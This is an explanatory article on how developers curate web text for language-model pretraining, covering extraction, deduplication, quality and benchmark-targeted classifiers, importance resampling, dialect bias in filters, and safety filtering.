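# Curating web-scale pretraining data with a few trusted labels

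## Why web text must be sorted with few reliable labels

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from text that its developers collect mainly from the web. Choosing which text to train on is called data curation. People can carefully judge a few hundred or a few thousand documents, but the collection contains hundreds of billions. Software therefore has to make nearly all of the choices, and the practical problem is how to use the small set of human judgments to guide it.

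Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, the smallest units that a model handles. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, note that a token can be a byte, a character, a piece of a word or something longer. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that really comes next receives more probability. The quantity that training lowers is the loss, the average negative logarithm of that probability over a text of $N$ tokens:

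$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity, $e^L$, converts the loss into a number of tokens. A model with perplexity 29 is as uncertain, on average, as one that picks among 29 equally likely tokens. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) put the loss of blind guessing over their vocabulary at about 10.8, a perplexity of roughly 49,000. A billion-parameter model they trained on a small sample of raw web text reached a loss of 3.37, or a perplexity of 29, on three cleaner test collections.

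The formula gives a token from a cookie notice the same weight as a token from a chemistry lecture. If developers prefer the lecture, they have to select for it when choosing the text.

### The size of the pool

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and, according to Albalak and colleagues, grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The standard research pool drawn from it belongs to DCLM, a benchmark in which participants compete to choose training data while the model and training recipe stay fixed. Li, Fang and colleagues built this pool from all of Common Crawl before 2023 (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). It holds 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, an average of 1,200 tokens per document.

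If a person needs one minute to judge a document, judging the whole pool of 200 billion documents would take about 1.7 million working years of 2,000 hours each. A thousand people working full-time for a year would get through 0.06% of it. The DCLM team collected human judgements on 499 documents, one for every 400 million in the pool.

The team kept 3.8 trillion of those 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. Mohri and colleagues ran the released filtering code on a random sample, counted with their own tokenizer, and got 2.1%. In their run, 28.2% of tokens remained after the English filter, 13% after the full set of hand-written rules, and 2.1% after deduplication and a final quality classifier. Most of the pool is therefore gone before the quality classifier runs. The English filter, which makes the largest cut, is itself a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell languages apart.

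### One page on its way through the pipeline

Common Crawl contains the web version of a list of antiques markets that the New York Times printed in May 1990. The crawler stored the page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, so the words have to be extracted. Common Crawl's own plain-text version of the page opens with a warning about Internet Explorer 9 and includes the newspaper's menus, from Politics to the Crossword, with the market list somewhere in the middle. Dedicated extraction tools return text much closer to the list itself. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on text from two such tools and on Common Crawl's own text. The models trained on the dedicated tools' text scored 24.1 and 24.5 on CORE, an average over 22 tests on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, while the model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7.

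The next step is language identification, usually with fastText, a small, fast text classifier that returns a confidence for each language. A typical pipeline keeps pages whose confidence for English exceeds 0.5. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a pipeline with three successive language checks, cites a recall of 1.000 for English and 0.984 for Chinese on a standard language-identification benchmark. Crawled pages are messier than benchmark passages, so recall on them is probably lower.

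Curators next remove duplicates. If the crawler fetched the antiques page in two different years, the archive holds two nearly identical records. Exact deduplication computes a fingerprint of each document and keeps one copy per fingerprint. At this step, *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, shrank from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Fuzzy deduplication catches copies with small changes. It breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares two documents by their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct runs they share divided by the total number of distinct runs across the two. A common setting treats a pair above 0.8 as duplicates.

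Some repetition remains even after that. *CuraWeb* found families of pages with the same skeleton and different numbers, such as salary calculators for different American states. Some families contained hundreds of thousands of documents. Semantic deduplication looks for these pages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's meaning. Among the document pairs that the chosen embedding model rated most similar, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged 37.5% to be false alarms. Requiring several matches before removing anything reduced this to 28%.

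Filtering removes whole documents that fail some test. One widely used rule requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "and". The antiques list meets this requirement in its first sentence. After applying such rules, many pipelines use a quality classifier, which scores documents by how closely they resemble trusted text. DCLM keeps the highest-scoring tenth.

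The last step is mixing, which sets how often the surviving text appears in training. Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as assigning each document a whole number: 0 drops it, 1 keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. A filter uses only 0 and 1, while mixing can use any whole number, usually the same one for an entire source. The open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) trained first on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material in a shorter late stage called midtraining. How much mixing helps depends on the earlier steps. In the DCLM experiments, making Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources one third of the data raised the score of a lightly filtered web corpus from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered that of the strictly filtered one from 31.1 to 29.9.

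### Selection before the first filter

Most open datasets use a single tool, often chosen for its speed, to extract the text from every web page. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three such tools, resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, by running the same pages through each and applying the same DCLM filters and deduplication to the outputs. The resulting models scored about the same on standard language benchmarks, but 61% of all the pages that survived filtering and deduplication did so under only one of the three tools.

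Later filters evaluate only the extracted text, so the choice of extractor can affect which pages survive. jusText, for instance, splits a page into blocks and keeps those that look like running English sentences, so it tends to delete tables and code. A page that is mostly a table may then be reduced to a few stray lines and fail the filters. The differences between extractors are partly systematic. On 26.7% of the larger web domains, one extractor supplied at least 60% of the surviving pages.

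Keeping every page that survives under any of the three extractors yields 71% more tokens, but part of that gain comes from loosening the quality threshold for two of them. At equal thresholds the gain was about 47%, from 193 to 283 billion tokens in one setting. After a second round of deduplication, which removes near-copies that came in through different extractors, the gain was up to 58%. Performance held up on the broad benchmark average, which stayed between 47 and 48. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over dozens of school and professional subjects, the model trained on the enlarged set scored 50.8, compared with 52.9 for the model trained on the single-extractor set. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs at this size, so a two-point gap in either direction may be noise.

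For tables, the extractor's effect is unintended but too large to be noise. After table-heavy pages were added to the training mix, the model answered 11.9% of questions about Wikipedia tables correctly with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. The jusText score is barely above the 1.1% of a model that had more training but no added tables. Effects elsewhere are smaller. *Dripper* (2025), which presents an extractor built on a small language model, reports a 1.08% gain over trafilatura across 13 benchmarks, using the same source pages and cleaning steps.

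So earlier steps have already selected the text in a pool before anyone trains a filter on it. A trusted set cannot recover page content that the extractor discarded.

### Trusted labels and how to score a filter

A trusted label is a judgement that a curator will treat as correct, such as an expert's verdict on a single document. Membership of a curated corpus can also serve as a label, and it takes much less work to obtain. Wikipedia's editors, for example, have already judged its articles, so every article can count as a good example. A benchmark item, such as an exam question with a known answer, shows what the model should be able to do, but not which documents would teach it. A curator can also write a rule and have a human or machine annotator apply it, provided that somebody checks a sample of the annotator's work. *CuraWeb* assessed its filtering rules this way, using a model to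 annotate samples and people to verify the annotations.

A classifier carries such labels over to new documents. It takes in a document and returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision, for example to keep everything above 0.9. Two numbers describe how good the decisions are. Write $TP$ for the documents that a filter flags correctly, $FP$ for those it flags wrongly, and $FN$ for those it should have flagged and missed. Then

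$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A spam filter that flags 100 documents, 80 of them correctly, in a collection with 200 spam documents has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.53. This is below their ordinary average of 0.6 because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower value. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

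The precision and recall reported for the *CuraWeb* rules refer to different classes of documents. The 90% precision is for the documents the rules remove, and the 90 to 95% recall is for the good documents they should keep. The rules removed 4.9 billion documents. If the sampled precision holds for all of them, about half a billion were removed by mistake.

### Three ways for the data to be wrong

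Text from a good page can still be noisy, as in the version of the antiques list with the browser warning and the crossword link. The text that would reach the model is damaged, and fixing it takes better extraction rather than better labels.

Labels can also be unreliable. For *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors whether documents would be useful for training a language model, with three people judging each of 499 documents. Although these specialists had written instructions and worked examples, average agreement between annotators was 71%, and all three agreed on only 281 documents. If the question has a right answer, at least one of the three was wrong on each of the other 218.

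The third defect is a trusted set that differs from the web. Even if its labels are correct and its text is clean, a filter built on it can fail on documents unlike any it contains. Many standard filtering rules have thresholds tuned on general web text. One rule discards documents in which too small a share of the text is alphabetic, a sensible test for garbled pages that also removes mathematics. In *CuraWeb*, Li and colleagues lowered that threshold from 0.8 to 0.26, relaxed or dropped seven other rules, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules. The revised rules kept 87.3% of documents, while the originals kept 32.6%. They take this as proof that the old rules discard useful text on a large scale. The retention figures alone cannot prove that, because a filter that kept every document, useful or not, would retain even more. But it is clear enough from how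 the alphabetic rule works that it discards pages full of formulas.

Statisticians divide such differences into two kinds. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct label, or for a language model its correct continuation. Under covariate shift the inputs occur with different frequencies, while the right answer for each one stays the same:

$$p_{\text{trusted}}(x) \neq p_{\text{pool}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{trusted}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{pool}}(y \mid x)$$

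The formula pages are an example of covariate shift. A page of algebra is worth keeping in either collection, but the text used to tune the rule contained too little algebra. Under conditional shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so $p_{\text{trusted}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{pool}}(y \mid x)$. For example, the DCLM pool spans ten years of crawling, and "the population of the town is" has one correct continuation in a page from 2013 and another in a page from 2022. Adding more examples of rare inputs can correct covariate shift but not conditional shift, because the trusted set's answers remain wrong for the pool however large the set grows.

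The DCLM annotations may well contain a conditional shift of their own. The team measured how well several filters matched human judgements by the chance that a filter ranks a random good document above a random bad one. The filter closest to human judgement reached about 82% on this measure, yet the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31, but the fastText filters with the best and worst CORE results matched human judgements equally well, at about 73%. Whether a document counts as useful apparently differs depending on whether expert opinion or training results decide it. Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that human choices lack variety.

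### Capability and harm

Curators filter for two purposes, which are easy to confuse because both use the same methods. One is to make the model more capable for a given amount of training, and the other is to keep out harmful or sensitive material, such as private data, abuse or dangerous knowledge. Curators often do both in the same pipeline. *K2-V2* (2025) lists the removal of personal information as a stage between quality filtering and deduplication. The *CuraWeb* model filter goes further by scoring each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and deleting any document that falls short on even one.

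Capability and safety filters differ in which mistakes matter most. A capability filter that wrongly discards a good explanation of photosynthesis does little damage, because the web has thousands of others. For a safety filter, the main worry is missing a harmful document. Harmful text is also rare in the pool, so even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged documents are harmless. Benchmark scores show within one training run whether a capability filter worked, but a safety filter can work perfectly and leave every benchmark score unchanged or slightly lower.

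Evidence about filtering for capability therefore transfers badly to filtering out harmful or private content. Mohri and colleagues found that with enough computation, a model trained on an unfiltered pool reached a lower loss than models trained on any of five filtered versions. That result concerns capability, and the loss does not show whether the model also learned something it should not have. Similarly, combining the output of several text extractors yields more pages, but Li and colleagues warn that the extra pages may contain personal information and harmful text that a single extractor would have missed.

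## Saying what the model should learn from

A filter ranks documents, and no ranking is right until someone says what the model is for. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ask how anyone could rank a proof, a poem and a news article without a purpose in mind. The target distribution, which is the kind of text or set of tasks that the curated data should serve, supplies that purpose. Albalak and colleagues note that some targets are well defined, such as text in a given language, while others, such as "high-quality" text, are quite ambiguous.

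Curators can specify a target with a corpus of good examples, a set of test questions, a written rule, or a list of knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep. The choice matters even for ordinary pages, such as the following three. The first is an amateur's guide to replacing a washing-machine pump, clearly written in the first person with a few spelling mistakes. The second is a three-sentence encyclopedia entry on a small village, and the third is a review article for specialists on how influenza viruses adapt to new hosts. Because the pages are invented, the rankings below are informed guesses based on how real filters behave.

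### A corpus of good examples

The oldest method is to collect documents that seem trustworthy and train a classifier to distinguish them from random text in the pool. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI used Wikipedia, books, and web pages that had earned at least three upvotes on Reddit. For its LLaMA models, Meta used pages that Wikipedia articles cite. The DCLM team instead used OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and ELI5, which comes from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2026) reports 240,000 documents for OpenHermes-2.5 and 325,000 for ELI5.

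The classifier is trained on two sets of documents, with no information about why one is preferred. Wikipedia differs from the average web page in topic, tone, length and accuracy, and the classifier will use any difference that separates the two sets. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and found no significant difference between its scores for articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Topic and length affected scores much more. Among opinion pieces from school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and each doubling of length added 9 points.

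The same trusted corpus can give a model different targets, depending on how the filter uses it. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared two filters trained on Wikipedia, a classifier and a small language model that scored pages by perplexity. Across 50 web topics, the two filters' average scores had a correlation of only 0.38.

A filter trained on GPT-3's examples would probably rank the influenza review first because it is long, formal and impersonal. The village entry matches Wikipedia's style but is very short. The pump guide loses about 5 points for using "I" and "you", and this filter also tends to give household topics low scores. A filter trained on DCLM's examples would probably rank the guide first, because it explains a practical problem in plain words, and the village entry last.

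### A set of test questions

Instead of collecting good documents, a curator can collect the questions that the finished model should answer. Mizrahi and colleagues call their version benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It takes three steps:

1. Draw 10 million documents from the pool, less than 0.1% of it, and compute embeddings for them and for every benchmark question.
2. For each question, rank the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score depends on the best rank that any question gives it.
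3. Train a fastText classifier to separate the top tenth of the sample from the rest, run it on the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of document $j$ for question $i$, and $v$ is a function that falls as the rank gets worse, the score in the second step is

$$S_j = \max_i v(r_{ij})$$

A document therefore only needs to be close to one question. When Mizrahi and colleagues instead scored documents by their average closeness to all the questions, the model's average score on ten standard benchmarks fell from 62.2 to 58.2.

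Training a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages, without the ranking step, also works worse, at 59.7. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, and Mizrahi and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy to teach it much of use. Exam questions do look very little like web pages.

The comparison of BETR with other filters involved training more than 500 models. With the ten benchmarks as its target, BETR reached the same average score as DCLM's filter with about 55% of the computation on DCLM's pool, and with 40% on Nemotron-CC, another web corpus. The benefit depended heavily on the task. Compared with no filtering on Nemotron-CC, BETR cut the computation needed for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by a factor of 10.4. For Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, the factor was 1.8. A filter can find the particular documents that contain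 science facts, but it has less to select for with pronouns, because nearly all text provides practice with them.

The same procedure can also take a corpus as its target, which allows a direct comparison of targets:

| Target given to BETR | Average on the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (no filtering) | 56.0 |
| GitHub | 52.3 |
| arXiv | 52.6 |
| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.3 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 60.2 |
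| DM Mathematics (mathematics problems) | 60.4 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Using Wikipedia, for years the standard example of good text, as the target worked no better here than not filtering. GPT-3's filter may still have been useful, because it used Wikipedia differently and alongside other sources. StackExchange also has the question-and-answer format but gained almost nothing, so the format alone does not seem to make a good target.

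The right strictness depends on the size of the training run. Mizrahi and colleagues tried keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and all of Nemotron-CC, and fitted the best share to keep, in percent, as

$$F_{\text{opt}}(C) = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The formula gives 4% at $10^{20}$ operations, 13% at $10^{22}$ and 22% at $10^{23}$. Of the four shares they tried, the best were 3%, 10% and 30% respectively. The runs behind the curves stopped at $6 \times 10^{21}$, so the value for $10^{23}$ is an extrapolation. Their explanation is that small models need concentrated data while large ones can learn from noisier, more varied text. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of text. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC holds only 630 billion tokens, and large production models train on 15 trillion or more.

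A precise target does not help when the pool already matches it. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) continued training a model on a pool of mathematical text very close to the target. Five selection methods averaged between 14.3 and 17.5 on eight mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 17.2 for training on the full pool and 16.4 for random selection.

How the three invented pages rank depends on which questions the curator includes. The ten benchmarks include PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and MMLU, which has a virology section, so the pump guide and the influenza review should both rank high. The village entry should rank high only if a trivia question happens to touch on it. If MMLU were the only target, the pump guide would rank lower. Among models trained for a single benchmark, the one aimed at PIQA scored 82.6 on PIQA and 27.0 on MMLU, where guessing gives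 25, while the one aimed at MMLU scored 74.1 on PIQA and 53.0 on MMLU. Kinds of writing that no benchmark tests, such as letters and most poetry, are selected only by chance.

### A written rule

A curator can also describe good text and have a language model grade documents against that description. AskLLM prompts a model to judge whether a document would be helpful for training. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of the FineWeb web corpus, keeps pages that score well for educational value. Developers may call a longer set of instructions, with principles and cases, a constitution, as Anthropic did with its rules on weapons knowledge.

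A rule can make distinctions that examples cannot, such as that spelling mistakes do not matter if the repair steps are correct. But whoever writes the rule cannot foresee every kind of page, so the grading model's own training determines how it grades pages the rule does not cover.

If the rule is to rate how well a page would teach a beginner, the pump guide ranks first and the influenza review, which assumes years of study, ranks at or near the bottom. If the curator changes "beginner" to "medical student", the review rises to the top. The curator can at least see which word caused the change, which is hard to do with a classifier trained on half a million documents.

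### Knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep

For safety filtering, the curator names a forget domain, which is knowledge the model should not acquire, and a retain domain, which is knowledge the filtering should leave intact. The classifier learns to tell them apart from examples of both. The pump guide and the village entry both stay in the dataset, and the specification does not rank them.

The influenza review is the hard case because most of it may be ordinary biology, with a few passages on the mutations that help a virus infect a new host. How the classifier labels it depends on the training examples near the boundary. If the forget examples are all virology and the retain examples are all recipes and sports reports, the classifier can separate them perfectly by removing every page about viruses. The retain set therefore needs to include harmless virology.

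This specification doesn't cover quality, so spam about washing machines stays in the data too. Quality filtering also can't replace safety filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic content remained after quality filtering.

### Whose writing counts as good

Any choice of good text also favours the people who write that kind of text. In the open copy of GPT-3's Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the domains supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news organisations dominate the largest of these domains. Gururangan and colleagues argue that a filter built on such sources encodes a language ideology, an unspoken belief about whose language is worth having.

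To test this, they collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School papers cover similar subjects in very different places, and a school's postcode links its paper to census data. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored every article, and a regression on 968 schools related each school's average score to its surroundings. With the other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county would score 6.9 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county. A school in an area where every adult has a university degree would score 5.9 points above one in an area where no adult does, and each doubling of local home values would add 1 point.

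These effects are real but modest. Together, the school and area factors explain 14% of the variation between schools. The regression also leaves out topic, which had a far larger effect on individual articles, so part of the gap may come from what the students wrote about. The filter would still be unfair in that case, because the rural articles would still be missing from the training data, but the remedy would be different.

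The filter's scores did not match other human standards of good writing either. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues studied the wider web, using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who ran each site and where. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-style classifier, they kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, they removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. In general, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

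The filters did not always favour privileged sources. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, with their editors and budgets, to do better than individuals, but the filters generally favoured individuals. A country's economic output was not significantly related to its scores. Geography mattered most in language identification. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed an English check. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others had names that the filter did not recognise as English.

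Dialect is the clearest case. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than mainstream white American English. An automatic detector labelled 0.03% of FineWeb documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. The detector is unreliable, however. Native speakers who checked samples of what it had found in another corpus confirmed features of the dialect in fewer than half, so the true shares are probably lower and the thirtyfold drop is only a rough figure.

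Keeping more of the detected text would not be enough. The same annotators judged 28.9% of the dialect texts that remained in that corpus inappropriate for a model to produce. They also judged about half of the texts with dialect features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from company social media accounts imitating the dialect.

The usual reply is that some selection is unavoidable, and that an explicit target at least lets people inspect and revise the choice. For example, a critic can read a list of benchmarks, notice that none contains African American Language, and propose one that does. Gururangan and colleagues agree that some selection is unavoidable and ask curators to document their criteria.

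This is a good argument for explicit targets, but reading the target is not enough to tell what it will exclude. A rule about educational value can remove dialect from the selection without mentioning it. In each of these studies, researchers found the pattern only when they ran the filters on text whose origin they knew something about. Revising the target can also lower performance. *DAiSy* (2026), which selects data while the model trains, tried a target drawn evenly from 16 web topics, and benchmark accuracy was about the same as with random selection. A target of highly educational pages raised the benchmark scores, although it contained no benchmark questions.

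### When the benchmark becomes the target

A model overfits a benchmark when its score rises without a matching gain in the broader ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Mizrahi and colleagues found little sign that BETR causes this by selecting pages that contain the answers. The average score was 62.3 when BETR targeted the benchmarks' training questions and 62.4 when it targeted the test questions. Removing pages that overlapped with the test questions changed the result by 0.2.

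The problem lies in the choice of subjects. They selected data for the ten standard benchmarks, then separately for 39 others, and tested each 7-billion-parameter model on both groups:

| Selection method | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Selecting data for the ten benchmarks gained 1.7 points over DCLM's filter on those benchmarks and lost 2.1 points elsewhere. Selecting for the 39 did not hurt results on the ten, which that selection had never used. The score of 46.4 is not a held-out result, because the selection used all the available questions from those 39 benchmarks. Even with that advantage, it beat DCLM's filter by only 0.1 points.

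Breadth seems to make a benchmark target safe. As Mizrahi and colleagues added benchmarks to the target, performance on the ten held-out benchmarks stayed flat from one to five target benchmarks and then rose steadily. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) offers similar evidence. It selected data for three language tasks, and the resulting model showed no gain on seven others. It therefore treats its results for known tasks as an upper limit on what to expect from unknown ones.

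The risk remains even when curators don't explicitly target a benchmark. The DCLM team chose its instruction data and forum explanations by trying candidate sets and testing the resulting models on benchmarks. Li and colleagues report that details of the filtering model moved MMLU accuracy from 35% to 44%, which gives curators a strong reason to keep whatever scores best. A held-out task is a fair check only if nobody consulted it while choosing the filter, and it can reveal losses only in the abilities it tests. Deas and colleagues consider standard benchmarks unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could remove nearly every example of it without lowering a score in either column of the table.

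## Scoring documents by their resemblance to trusted text

Once a curator has chosen a corpus of good examples, a small classifier can compare every page in the pool with it. The method is cheap enough to run on trillions of tokens, and Nait Saada and colleagues describe it as a cornerstone of data processing. It has four steps:

1. Turn each document into numbers. Nait Saada and colleagues use sBert, a small neural network that represents a document as 384 numbers. The DCLM filter uses fastText, which works from words and pairs of neighbouring words.
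2. Take equal numbers of documents from the trusted set and the pool, and train a classifier to tell which of the two each document came from.
3. Score a sample of the pool to find the threshold that only the desired fraction $k$ of documents exceeds.
4. Score the whole pool and keep everything above the threshold.

For the DCLM filter, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them trusted, and set $k$ to 10%. They compared versions of the filter by training 7-billion-parameter models on the selected text. The models scored 35.7 on CORE with Wikipedia as the trusted set, 37.5 with an imitation of GPT-3's trusted set, and 41.0 with OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5. Keeping 15% of documents instead of 10% lowered the best score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7.

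The pool documents are random web pages, some of them excellent, so the score can't directly measure quality. A short calculation shows what it does measure.

### What the score measures

Write $p_T(x)$ for the probability that a random draw from the trusted set gives document $x$, and $p_P(x)$ for the same probability in the pool. Training lowers the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. If the classifier gives $x$ the score $s$, then $x$ contributes to this average in proportion to

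$$-p_T(x)\log s - p_P(x)\log(1-s)$$

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when $p_T(x)/s = p_P(x)/(1-s)$. Solving for $s$ gives the ideal score:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x)+p_P(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_P(x)}$$

Because $s$ rises whenever $r$ rises, the filter ranks documents by the ratio $r$.

Suppose a worked physics problem has probability 0.02 in the trusted set and 0.001 in the pool, so its ratio is 20 and its score is 0.95. A page of cooking advice has probabilities 0.10 and 0.05, so its ratio is 2 and its score is 0.67. The physics problem ranks higher, although the cooking page is five times as likely in the trusted set, because the score depends on how much more likely a document is in the trusted set than in the pool.

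Using equal numbers of trusted and pool documents in the second step affects the scores but not the ranking. With ten pool documents for every trusted one, the ideal score would be $r/(r+10)$, which is lower for every document but keeps them in the same order.

A real classifier only approximates this ratio, using the features it receives. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and trained it on 240 million words of trusted text and the same amount of web text. It distinguished held-out samples of the two with an F1 of 90.4%. That score reflects how different the two collections look, but doesn't measure whether the difference is worth selecting for.

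### Hard cuts, random thresholds and resampling

A fixed threshold does not reproduce the trusted set's proportions. Suppose the two example documents represent two kinds of page in a pool of a million documents. The pool then holds 1,000 physics problems and 50,000 cooking pages, or 50 cooking pages for each physics problem, while the trusted set has 5 for each. A threshold between the two scores keeps only the physics problems, and a threshold below both keeps every page of both kinds, which leaves the ratio at 50 to 1.

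OpenAI used a random threshold for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its filter drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few large ones. The filter kept the document if that number exceeded $1-s$. With the setting OpenAI chose, $\alpha = 9$, the chance of keeping a document works out as

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2-s)^{-9}$$

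The chance of keeping the document is 66% for the physics problem, 7.5% for the cooking page and 0.2% for a document that scores zero. The aim was to keep mostly high-scoring pages and a few that were unlike the trusted set.

In the example, the rule keeps about 5.7 cooking pages per physics problem. This is close to the trusted set's proportions only by luck, because a document with a ratio of 100 should be five times as likely to be kept as one with a ratio of 20, and the rule makes it only 1.4 times as likely. OpenAI chose $\alpha$ to match the scores of its Reddit-linked pages. *The Pile* (2021), a public collection of text from many sources, used the same rule with $\alpha = 3$ to get the amount of web text it needed. That setting kept 24% of documents, and $\alpha = 9$ would have kept 6%.

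Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, criticised the random threshold because nothing guarantees what mixture comes out. Importance resampling starts from the same ratio but makes each document's chance of selection proportional to it. Documents of type $x$ occur in the pool with probability $p_P(x)$, so after resampling they occur in proportion to

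$$p_P(x) \cdot \frac{p_T(x)}{p_P(x)} = p_T(x)$$

The resulting sample approaches the trusted distribution. In the example, each physics problem gets ten times the weight of each cooking page, so the ratio of cooking pages to physics problems falls from 50:1 to 5:1. The supply of rare text limits the sample's size, however. Physics problems should make up 2% of the sample and the pool has only 1,000 of them, so their share falls below 2% once the sample exceeds 50,000 documents.

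Nobody can estimate the probability of a whole document directly, because almost every document is unique. Xie and colleagues replace it with word counts. They list a document's words and pairs of neighbouring words, and use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a number, to assign each item to one of 10,000 buckets. Counting how often each bucket occurs in the trusted set and in the pool gives two sets of frequencies, $\gamma_T$ and $\gamma_P$. If $z_j$ is the number of the document's items in bucket $j$, its weight is

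$$w = \prod_{j=1}^{10{,}000}\left(\frac{\gamma_T[j]}{\gamma_P[j]}\right)^{z_j}$$

The last step draws documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $w$. One machine with 96 processor cores selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours.

Xie and colleagues tested the method in two settings. They continued training an existing model, RoBERTa, on text selected separately for each of eight tasks, such as classifying biomedical papers or film reviews. They also trained new models on text selected to resemble Wikipedia and books, and evaluated those models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

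| Selection from the Pile | Eight tasks (average F1) | GLUE (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.6 | 80.3 |
| Classifier with GPT-3's random threshold | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Classifier with a hard cut | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Importance resampling | 83.8 | 82.3 |

Resampling clearly beats the random threshold, but its advantage over a hard cut is weak. The two are level on the eight tasks. On GLUE, resampling leads by 0.8 points, but the lead falls to 0.2 without RTE, a test on which results varied by nearly 3 points between repeated runs.

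*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports less favourable results for resampling on newer web corpora, with models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. The target was the text of seven benchmarks. When the larger model was trained on data selected from FineWeb-Edu, resampling scored 62.8 on those seven, the same as random selection. On four other benchmarks it scored 43.4, against 44.9 for random selection, and it scored below random selection on these four for every combination of corpus and model size.

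Document length explains part of the problem. The weight multiplies one factor for every word and word pair, so small differences compound. If each word and word pair is 1% more frequent in the trusted set than in the pool, a 100-word document gets a weight of about 7 and a 1,000-word document gets one above 400 million. Xie and colleagues cut the Pile into pieces of 128 words, so their experiments were very unlikely to reveal this effect.

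### Better benchmark scores from a worse match

Many curators would justify a quality classifier by saying that it finds more text like the trusted set, which they would train on directly if it were large enough. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this belief. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. Most of their models had 350 million parameters and were trained on 8 billion tokens. They built filters from several trusted sets, including OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers), KnowledgePile (a million documents), OpenHermes and ELI5 (the pair used in DCLM), and OpenWebMath. One filter used 2,250 questions from ARC-Easy, the school science benchmark that was also their main test.

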